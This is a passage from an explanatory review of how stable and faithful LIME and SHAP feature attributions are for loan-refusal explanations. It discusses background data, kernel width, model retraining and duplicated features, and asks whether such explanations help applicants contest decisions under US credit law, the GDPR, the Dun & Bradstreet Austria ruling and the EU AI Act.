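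Hwang and colleagues compared explanations with those computed from the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, K-means backgrounds gave more repeatable explanations than random ones, but the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random backgrounds.

Another method, "compress then explain", selects real rows that together resemble the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs of runs with different top features from 42.9% to 32.0%.

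### Random copies and kernel width in LIME

LIME fits its surrogate to randomly altered copies of the input, so each run uses different points. *Green LIME* (2025) traces the most frequent criticism of the method to this randomness. Setting a random seed makes the result repeatable but only selects one of the possible explanations.

With 5,000 copies per explanation, Patel found a median rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs, against 0.997 for Kernel SHAP on the same people. The top three features were the same in the typical pair. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME explanations for each of 100 pictures. Agreement among their rankings of the ten most important regions averaged 0.889, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Rerunning LIME therefore tends to reorder the list without replacing it, at least with this many copies.

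The kernel width, the σ in LIME's weighting formula, is a harder problem. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) applied LIME to a random forest trained on the German credit data. When they halved the width, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. For an applicant, this can mean that a feature shown as counting against them is now shown as counting in their favour. Some of those coefficients may have been close to zero, where a change of sign means little, and others may have changed because LIME drew new random copies.

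More copies would reduce the random variation, but they can't show which width to use. According to *Green LIME*, the width should be small where the model is highly nonlinear, but the person running LIME usually doesn't know where that is. Researchers have proposed choosing a width by running LIME many times and balancing two criteria. This takes a lot of computation, and the chosen width still depends on the criteria.

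### Retraining the model

When Hwang and colleagues kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model, the explanations changed as well. On the two small data sets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background did, but on the two large ones it caused less. This makes sense because a model trained on a few hundred rows is more affected by chance during training. The main source of disagreement affects what a lender should fix first, since a better explainer won't help much if the model itself changes a lot when retrained.

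*Local MDI+* (2025) describes a similar test with random forests. The researchers fitted five forests to each data set, changing only the random seed, and counted how many different features reached the top of the ranking for the same case. Their own method produced the fewest, which they present as an advantage.

Such consistency is not necessarily an advantage, because the five forests may rely on different features, and an explanation that ignored those differences would be stable but unfaithful.

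*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently. Between pairs of these models, SHAP's top features diverged in 10 to 12% of cases, while LIME's almost never did. For 27 models that predicted wine quality, LIME gave the same top feature for practically every test input, although the models came from two different families. The researchers do not count this agreement as a success for LIME, because its explanations may not reflect how the models differ.

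When a bank refuses an applicant, it should explain the version of the model that made the decision. An accurate explanation of a later version may describe a different decision rule.

### Different methods, different lists

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all accepted that the numbers are not comparable, because LIME gives coefficients and SHAP gives shares of an output.

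The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS, and stronger still on news articles.

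Only one of the 15 pairs compares LIME with SHAP, so these well-known results are limited evidence about the two methods. On images, where both methods scored the same regions, their average rank correlation was 0.90.

A newer comparison, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), found weaker agreement between LIME and SHAP on the German credit data. Three versions of SHAP ranked the same ten features highest, and two of them, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, put seven of those features in the same positions. LIME's top ten included only six of them. If the model used all 20 original features, two random top tens would share five on average, so six would be barely better than chance.

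Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. In the loan example, SHAP gave missed payments 0 and the surrogate gave them the steepest slope, and both were correct because they measure different things. Disagreement becomes a problem when someone has to choose one ranking. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed practitioners either relying on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict.

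### Binning and merging features

The ranking also depends on how the data represent each feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of one person in a census income data set. When age was given in years, it had the largest SHAP value, 0.99. The researchers then divided age into 12 bins of equal width and gave everyone in a bin that bin's median age. They did not change the model, but age fell to fifth place, with a value of 0.37.

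In the loan example, suppose the bank records every income from 2 to 6 as 4, and the average income stays at 5. The applicant's income of 3 becomes 4, so its SHAP value shrinks from −4 to 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, and history, at −4, now ranks first. The score rises from 5 to 7, but the bank still refuses.

Hwang and colleagues also report shifts of up to 20 places, but they retrained the model on the binned data in those experiments, so the model may have changed along with the explanation. They also found that the importance of race fell close to zero when they merged White and Black people into one category in data on public health insurance.

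Patel tested how common such shifts are when the model is frozen, using a random forest, 120 people and six ways of binning age. Binning typically changed age's SHAP value by 2.4 to 59 times as much as ordinary reruns did. The overall ranking hardly changed. The median correlation between the rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. But with three wide bins, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people.

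So the drop from first to fifth is possible but probably not typical. Patel's evidence covers one feature in one data set, and an applicant whose two main reasons are nearly tied could still get a different letter. LIME's values for age changed less than SHAP's. In most conditions they changed no more than they did between reruns, partly because LIME was noisier to begin with.

The party that supplies an explanation can also manipulate it, by choosing whichever settings or data produce the ranking it prefers.

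### How well the surrogate fits

A perfectly repeatable ranking may still misdescribe the model. For LIME, the usual check is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered copies that the surrogate reproduces. In Patel's test, the median R² was 0.545, so the typical surrogate failed to reproduce almost half of the variation, and 20.3% of the explanations scored below 0.5. Turning on LIME's default binning raised the median to about 0.62.

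*Which LIME should I trust?* attributes poor fits to perturbed copies that make little sense as inputs, surrogates that are too simple, and unsuitable representations of the features. A good fit does not show that the attributions are stable, since the median R² in Patel's experiment stayed almost constant even when binning changed them.

Kernel SHAP has no comparable warning sign. Its values add up to the right total by construction, and did so to within rounding error every time in the same experiment, but they would do so just as exactly with unsuitable background data. Mothilal and colleagues' tests of necessity and sufficiency offer an outside check, though SHAP was not designed to measure either property.

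Amoukou and Brunel argue that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent what a model does near a particular input. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas, as a bank's model would if it scored existing customers by income alone and new customers by history alone. Suppose half of past applicants are existing customers, the average income is 5, the average history is 6, and customer status, income and history are independent. An existing customer with an income of 5 and a history of 2 then gets a score of 5.

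The SHAP values are 0 for income, −1 for history and +0.5 for being an existing customer. They correctly sum to −0.5, the difference between this score and the average of 5.5. But history has the largest absolute value, and the bank's formula for existing customers doesn't use it. History gets −1 because SHAP also includes cases in which the customer's status is unknown, and the other formula applies in half of those.

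Whether this is an error depends on the question. If the baseline is all applicants, history matters because a short one would have hurt this customer if they had been new. History would get 0 if the bank used only existing customers as the baseline. Amoukou and Brunel's own remedy also narrows the comparison. It groups cases on which the model behaves similarly and measures importance within each group, so its results depend on how good the grouping is.

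### Applications that could not exist

When SHAP fills in absent features, it can create impossible combinations. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. A loan model, for example, might include the monthly payment, the number of months and the total repayment. If SHAP keeps the applicant's payment and number of months but takes the total from someone else, the figures no longer agree. No such case appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary.

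LIME has a similar problem because it alters features independently. For images, researchers have tried filling the deleted regions with realistic content instead of grey. In *Inpainting Insights*, the two variants of LIME that did this were less stable than the original, with average agreement of 0.852 and 0.723, compared with 0.889 for the original.

For SHAP, the alternative is a different value function. The two main candidates are

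$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where x_S stands for the applicant's values of the known features and X with the barred S for the absent ones. The interventional version, on the left, is Kernel SHAP's shortcut of filling in absent features from the baseline. The conditional version is Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which uses only people who match the applicant on the known features and so never leaves the range of realistic cases.

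The choice also determines whether a feature can get credit for helping to predict other features. In Merrick and Taly's example of the moving company, the conditional version credited lifting ability although the model used only sex. Similarly, if race predicts postcode, the conditional version would usually credit race in a lending model that uses postcode but ignores race.

An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want the conditional value, which can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical, and an applicant who wants to know which form entries affected the score would probably agree. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a catch-22, because the first depends on unrealistic inputs and the second requires a great deal of extra modelling. In principle, someone has to estimate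 a separate distribution for every set of known features, and mistakes in those estimates end up in the explanation. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, but a list of SHAP values doesn't show which one the lender used.

### Adding a duplicate feature

The conditional version can also give a different explanation when a redundant feature is added. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, then add a feature C that is always identical to B. The explanation should ideally stay the same, since C contains no new information.

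In the loan example, the bank might record both annual and monthly income. If the features don't interact, each column gets −2, half of income's −4. History stays at −4 and now ranks as the main reason for the refusal, although the bank has no new information and scores everyone as before.

When features interact, the duplicate also changes the value of A. Write Δ(A, B) for the change in output when A becomes known after B, and Δ(A, ∅) for the change when A becomes known first. Without and with the duplicate, A's Shapley values are

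$$\phi(A) = \tfrac12\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac12\Delta(A,B), \qquad \phi(A) = \tfrac13\Delta(A,\varnothing) + \tfrac23\Delta(A,B)$$

In a random order of three features, A comes after at least one of the two identical ones two thirds of the time. With only two features, it comes after B half of the time. The value of B changes too:

$$\phi(B) = \phi(C) = \tfrac13\Delta(B,\varnothing) + \tfrac16\Delta(B,A)$$

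because B adds information only if it comes before C.

Suppose A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 equally often, and the score is 6 × A × B. For someone with +1 on both, the score is 6, but knowing only one feature leaves the expected score at 0. With just these two features, SHAP gives A and B 3 each. If C, a duplicate of B, is added, A gets 4 and B and C get 1 each. A moves from a tie to a clear lead, and the two copies together get 2, less than B got alone.

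Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected characteristic and C is an innocuous feature that tracks it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about whether to include C will report different values for B. One proposed remedy gives all the credit to whichever feature causes the other. This removes the problem if someone knows which feature that is, but the values then depend on how much causal knowledge was used to compute them.

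If the model ignores a duplicate column, the interventional version of SHAP handles it better, because the duplicate gets 0 and the other features' scores don't change. But if training has spread the weight over both columns, SHAP splits the credit between them, and it runs the model on applications whose monthly and annual incomes contradict each other.

### Exact values for tree models

Some of these problems have good technical solutions. TreeSHAP computes SHAP values without sampling for decision trees and ensembles of them, which include many credit models. Its conditional version uses counts of how many training cases reached each leaf, so rerunning it on the same model gives the same values. A lender with a boosted-tree model therefore has little excuse for giving reasons that change on every run.

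TreeSHAP does not help with neural networks, and its values can still change when the lender retrains the model. It also has conditional and interventional versions, which can disagree, and the interventional one still needs a background. According to Kumar and colleagues, even the conditional version gives no credit to features that the trees don't use, because the trees contain no information about them. An auditor who used that version to look for a proxy for race could wrongly conclude that there was none. Exact computation also doesn't change the result for the bank with two scoring formulas, because the −1 for history was already exact.

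### Larger backgrounds

Larger random background samples differ less from each other. In Hwang and colleagues' 2026 study, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit. On the diabetes data, using the whole training set as the background removed the disagreement. On the German credit data, about 9 to 13% of pairs still differed with the full background for two neural models, presumably because feature sets were still sampled.

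Computing time is a weaker objection to using more background rows than it may appear. Explaining 9,000 cases with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per case. That is slow for an experiment on thousands of people but acceptable for explaining a loan refusal to one applicant.

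The larger background makes the comparison with the average person more precise, but the applicant may want a different comparison. If the lender chose references to fit the applicant's question, such as the 100 nearest accepted applicants in Counterfactual SHAP, it would not need to draw them at random. The ranking would then depend on how the lender defined "nearest", but the lender could disclose that definition.

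### Reporting several runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting a distribution of explanations instead of a single run. For the German credit applicant with the unstable list, this would mean reporting the table of medians, ranges and ranks above. They also suggest naming a stable core of features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. They offer this rule as an illustration and have not tested whether it is a safe cut-off.

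*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a stability measure that may need only a handful of runs. Its results for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although on one data set five runs appeared to overstate how clearly the features differed.

Repeated runs would still be necessary with conditional values. Hwang and colleagues found that, with FT-Transformer on the diabetes data, two runs of a conditional method gave different top features for 5.2% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for ordinary Kernel SHAP.

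A distribution of explanations reflects only what was varied between runs. Repeated SHAP runs with a K-means background would look consistent while differing from the full-data explanation, and repeated LIME runs at one kernel width would not show that another width reverses the sign of a feature's weight. For the German credit applicant, the stable core is empty. An honest explanation to this person would be that the method found no dependable main reason. That is better than giving a false reason, but it still doesn't explain the refusal.

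## Whether attributions help a person contest a decision

Someone seeking recourse accepts the lender's rule, while someone contesting a refusal claims that the lender should have decided differently on the existing facts. A feature such as a wrongly recorded missed payment can therefore be decisive in an appeal even if it is useless for recourse.

The notices that US lenders send after a refusal have to support both recourse and contesting the decision. Cheon and colleagues list recourse as one use of these notices, alongside revealing discrimination and data errors, both grounds for contesting the refusal.

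In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied what legal experts expect of explanations under European law. They assume that people can contest an automated decision only if they at least partly understand it. They also accept the view of some legal scholars that the right to contest serves to correct errors, change unjust outcomes and make decisions more consistent.

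### Four grounds for a challenge

The evidence a refused applicant needs depends on whether they argue that the data were wrong, that the model used a factor the law forbids, that the lender's rule has no good justification, or that the lender overlooked something relevant.

One reason to contest a decision is that it used wrong data. In the original loan example, where the applicant needed a score of 8, missed payments had a SHAP value of 0, so an applicant who checked only the features with large values would miss an error in the missed-payments entry. The counterfactual "one missed payment fewer" would direct the applicant to that entry.

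Counterfactuals can miss errors too. Suppose the missed payment is real, but the bank recorded the applicant's income as 3 when it was 4, and their history as 2 when it was 3. The correct score is 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, so the bank should have approved the loan. The counterfactuals that change one feature require 1.5 more income or 3 more history, and neither error is that large. An applicant who saw only those two might conclude that the errors made no difference. This applicant needs a copy of the data to find the errors and a rerun of the model on the corrected record to show that they mattered, neither of which requires an explanation method.

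A ranking is more useful when the complaint is about a forbidden factor. If the lender fills in absent features from a baseline, a nonzero SHAP value for sex shows that the model used it, barring small numerical errors. A value of 0 doesn't show that the model ignored sex, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's sex and turns the refusal into an approval is stronger evidence, because it shows that this decision depended on sex. However, the lender usually chooses which counterfactual to send, and can pick one that leaves sex unchanged.

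If the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, race won't appear in either kind of explanation. The applicant then needs figures on how the model treats different groups, which a letter about one application doesn't contain.

A counterfactual can expose an unjustified rule in a model. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on the Give Me Some Credit data and found a rejected applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who would have been approved if that income had fallen by 581 or more, while no increase would have won approval. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%.

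Cheon and colleagues present these cases as traps for people who try to act on a vague explanation. They would also be good grounds for an appeal, because a bank would struggle to defend refusing someone for earning too much. A SHAP list would just name monthly income, and most applicants would assume that theirs was too low. But the counterfactual doesn't prove that the rule is unjustified, because some odd-looking rules do predict defaults. The applicant would have to ask the bank for evidence that this one does.

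An applicant might also have earned little last year because of parental leave that has since ended. If the model has no input for parental leave, neither SHAP nor a counterfactual can include it. A complete list of the model's inputs would show that the bank never considered it, and the applicant would then need somebody at the bank with the authority to take it into account. A ranking offers some help, because if it shows that income counted heavily against the applicant, they know to explain why their income was low.

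### What the legal texts ask for

Some laws require lenders to give something close to a ranking of the factors behind a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead suggested a explanation close to a counterfactual. The main texts are that judgment, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that it interprets, the EU AI Act, and Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

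| Text | What it asks for | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The "principal reasons" for the refusal | A ranking, even without numbers |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The text leaves this open |
| Court of Justice on Article 15(1)(h) | Possibly, how far different data would have changed the result | Counterfactuals |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision" | A ranking, plus a description of the procedure |

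### Principal reasons in US law

In its official interpretation of Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons for a lender to give, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The official example, quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, is that a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

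A lender can meet this standard by naming the four features that count most against the applicant and leaving out their SHAP values. According to Cheon and colleagues, companies typically build their notices this way. The applicant doesn't learn how much each feature mattered or in which direction it would have to change.

Under Regulation B, as America's Credit Unions quotes it, a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. "You scored 5 and needed 8" would therefore not be enough by itself, although it would give the applicant information that the list of reasons leaves out.

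A lender that uses LIME or SHAP is more likely to break the rule's accuracy requirement than any other part of it. If a second run of the same method would have given a different main reason, the lender can hardly be confident that the letter it sent was accurate. The requirement also lets the applicant contest the stated reasons, because a lender that names factors its model did not score has broken the rule even if the refusal was sound.

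A 2022 CFPB circular gave guidance on refusals based on complex algorithms. Another (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms even when those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused the applicant. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The official interpretation is not on that list. It still requires accurate reasons, and a reason is not accurate just because it appears on a checklist. But lenders and applicants no longer have the agency's explanation of how the requirement applies to a model with hundreds of inputs, where they are most likely to disagree.

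### The GDPR and the €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. When such a decision rests on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) also lets the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and State and colleagues describe an intense academic debate about it.

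The Court largely answered that question in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information also appeared to be false, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good even though the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

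A statement that several factors had equal weight is a crude feature attribution. SHAP would have given CK more information, because its values describe her own case and add up to a definite difference in score. But the problem the Austrian court identified could also arise with SHAP, since a person can know the weights and still not understand the result.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision. A company can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. It also can't just hand over a formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

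The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. A full list of SHAP values could help, but in the loan example, a lender that left out the zeros would hide the missed payment, which the model did use.

The Court comes closest to answering a why-not question in paragraph 62, where it writes that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data "would have led to a different result". For the loan applicant, this might be "we would have approved your application with one missed payment fewer, or with 1.5 more units of income". SHAP values don't contain this information.

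The paragraph doesn't oblige every lender to supply counterfactuals. The Court offers them as an example ("could, inter alia") and limits the remark to profiling of the kind in CK's case. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment omits the remark. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats it, but again says only that such information could be appropriate. The judgment also cites guidelines that tell companies to find simple ways of describing the criteria behind a decision, and a ranking might do that. A lender that sends only a ranking therefore isn't necessarily breaking the law, though it could cite the paragraph in its support if it sent well-chosen counterfactuals.

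According to a later paragraph, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference if the Austrian court establishes that the actual assessment differed from the result the company gave CK. This is another contrast, in which the fact is the finding that she was not creditworthy and the foil is the favourable result the company reported.

SHAP could be quite good at answering this question. If two formulas scored the same person, subtracting one set of SHAP values from the other would show which of her data the harsher formula treated less favourably. The same subtraction explains why a model preferred one class to another. CK could use the answer without changing anything about herself, because she would be contesting the switch from one formula to the other.

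### Checking the data and checking the explanation

The Court distinguishes understanding the logic from checking the data. The right to see one's personal data and verify that they are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the passage about logic. An applicant who suspects a clerical error can therefore ask for the record itself rather than infer the error from an explanation.

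It is harder to check whether the explanation is true. The Austrian court pointed out that a right to information would be useless if a company could supply false information. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. With these, she could have worked out an attribution and her own counterfactuals. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could test the company's account against other cases.

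The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard. It held that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The authority or court may be able to rerun the model or inspect the formula even if the applicant never can. This makes an unfaithful explanation riskier for the company, because an official might compare it with the real calculation.

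### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. In the wording adopted in 2024, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

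Article 86 should also cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a score, because a decision only has to be based on the system's output. It therefore extends beyond Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns solely automated decisions. A ranking could supply the "main elements". To describe the system's role, the bank would also have to say what happened to the score afterwards, for instance whether a fixed threshold or an employee turned it into a refusal. The wording does not require the bank to say what would have changed the outcome.

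It is unclear whether refused applicants can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. The amended text, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general start date, but the Chapter III rules that classify and regulate the high-risk systems listed in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses with the later date.

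Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amended Article 113 does not postpone. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the delay extends to the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model falls under Article 86 until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists such models and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86. Both readings are plausible, so for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about an automated refusal.

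### How often the listed features could help

US notices typically contain the kind of list that LIME and SHAP produce, so it is worth knowing how often such a list would help an applicant. Cheon and colleagues measured this with their responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to one feature that win approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x+a) = \text{approval} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

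Here x is the applicant, f is the model and A_j(x) is the set of permitted changes to feature j, along with their automatic effects on other features. A feature is responsive if its score is above 0.

The study permitted any change that did not break a rule applying to everyone, such as that people can't choose their age. Cheon and colleagues call the resulting score an upper bound, because an individual may face further limits. Those limits can't make an unhelpful feature helpful, but they can raise the score. For example, the applicant with three loans had a score of 2/3 for the number of loans. If they could afford to pay off only one, the score would rise to 1, because that change leads to approval.

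The study trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on each of three public data sets, HELOC (5,842 people), German credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). It converted the features to discrete values so that every permitted change could be checked. The table shows what could have helped the people each model refused, before they received any explanation.

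| Data set | Model | Changing one feature is enough | Several features must change | No permitted change helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German credit | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
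| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

The choice of model can matter more to applicants than the choice of explanation. On the HELOC dataset, logistic regression and XGBoost refused almost the same share of applicants (56.1% and 57.0%), but XGBoost left more than twice as large a share of them with no way to get approval.

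Cheon and colleagues then gave each refused person a list of the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores. They also tested "action-aware" versions, which set the scores of features nobody can change, such as age, to 0 before choosing the four. The next table shows how often a person could not win approval by changing just one of the listed features.

| Data set and model | LIME | SHAP | Action-aware LIME | Action-aware SHAP |
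|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% |

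These percentages make the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because they include people whom no single change could help. With logistic regression on HELOC, such people made up 59.0% of the refused applicants, so even a perfect ranking would have failed at least that often. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP identified at least one feature that could help in 55% of cases, action-aware SHAP in 72% and LIME in 18%.

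The German credit results are bad even after this correction. With logistic regression, 74.2% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP did not identify a useful feature for any of them. Action-aware SHAP identified one for 47% of these applicants. Filtering helped this much partly because only 9 of the 36 features in that version of the data are changeable.

For these two types of model, every ordinary LIME or SHAP list included at least one feature that could not help. The action-aware versions did best for SHAP with logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, where 22.8% of lists contained only features that could help. An applicant who worked on one reason from the letter could therefore easily choose one that would not help.

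The measure is strict in one respect, because it gives no credit for correctly advising someone to raise income and history together. Lists based on responsiveness scores contain only useful features by definition, so their perfect results are not independent evidence of usefulness. These lists were also shorter, averaging 2.3 features for logistic regression on HELOC, and many people got no list.

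In another test, Cheon and colleagues used only the continuous features of the Give Me Some Credit dataset and sampled 500 changes per feature for each of 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model had refused. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's lists, but changing it could win approval in only 20.6% of those cases. Fewer than 7% of the LIME and SHAP lists included at least one feature that met three conditions: changing it could win approval, any change beyond some threshold would also work, and the change had to be in the direction most people would expect.

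### People whose outcome could not change

LIME and SHAP also produced lists for people whom the model would have refused whatever they did. For one person in HELOC, no permitted change to any feature would have led to approval, but the SHAP list included the average number of years in their credit file and their use of revolving credit, which both look like things a borrower could improve over time.

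Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations in such cases and alerting developers or regulators. This would spare people wasted effort, and it makes sense if the explanation is only for recourse. But someone who can do nothing to get a loan has a particularly strong reason to contest the refusal, which requires knowing what it was based on.

Their own toy example shows the danger with data on 160 people and two features, whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model for these data approves only people under 60 with enough savings. It refuses people 60 or older even if they have enough savings, and nothing they can change will alter that decision.

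This person's responsiveness scores are 0 for both features, so a list based on them would be empty. SHAP, with absent features filled in from the data, gives age −0.41 and savings +0.16. These values correctly show that age counted against this person and savings did not. An unrestricted counterfactual is clearer, because it shows that the model would have approved the same person if they had been under 60. A search limited to changes people can make would find no counterfactual.

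Action-aware lists leave out age, sex and other features that applicants can't change. This makes the lists more useful for recourse, but the omitted features are also the most likely to reveal discrimination. The lending study doesn't account for this drawback. A lender that wanted to hide its use of age could truthfully say that it was only showing applicants what they could change.

The explanation would give the person over 60 an argument, but they might not win. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits lenders to consider age in certain credit-scoring systems, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the use of age was lawful.

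### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues showed academics and practitioners who work on law and AI several kinds of explanation for an automated decision on a bank credit application. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which in this study were similar applications with a different outcome. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

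The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out important information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation largely by whether it would allow people to exercise their rights. The Court reasons similarly, treating the ability to contest a decision as the main purpose of the information.

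The study also discusses how a bank may prefer an explanation that meets the legal minimum and discloses little about its model, while an applicant needs one that exposes weaknesses in the decision. The bank normally chooses the method, the baseline and the number of features, so an accurate explanation can still favour the bank.

Nine questionnaires can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. The researchers also chose the experts deliberately, so the group doesn't represent lawyers in general. If experts in this area of law struggle with the explanations, applicants without that background will probably struggle at least as much. But legal experts may want information that an applicant doesn't need. The experts also judged the explanations without having to use them to win an appeal.

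### Testing whether applicants can use them

Participants in Yin and Neubig's experiment predicted a language model's choice of word, and participants in Eberle and colleagues' experiment marked the words that justified a label. Neither task involved finding a mistake in a decision about oneself. The lending study and the tests of Counterfactual SHAP used simulated recipients. None of these results shows whether a ranking or a counterfactual leads to more successful appeals.

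To test directly whether attributions help people contest decisions, researchers could give participants refusal letters based on some cases with a known mistake and some with none. The mistake might be a payment wrongly recorded as missed or a rule that penalises higher income. Some participants would get an attribution ranking, some a counterfactual, and some only a copy of their data. The researchers would count how many people found the mistake, how many appealed against a correct decision, and how many appeals an independent reviewer upheld.

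Measuring only how well people understand the letter would not be enough, because an applicant can understand that missed payments have a SHAP value of 0 and overlook the false entry for that reason. The group that gets only the data is also important, because people in the EU can already ask for their data. If this group spots a clerical error as often as the groups given an explanation, the useful comparison between rankings and counterfactuals is in cases where the record is correct and the lender's rule is the problem.
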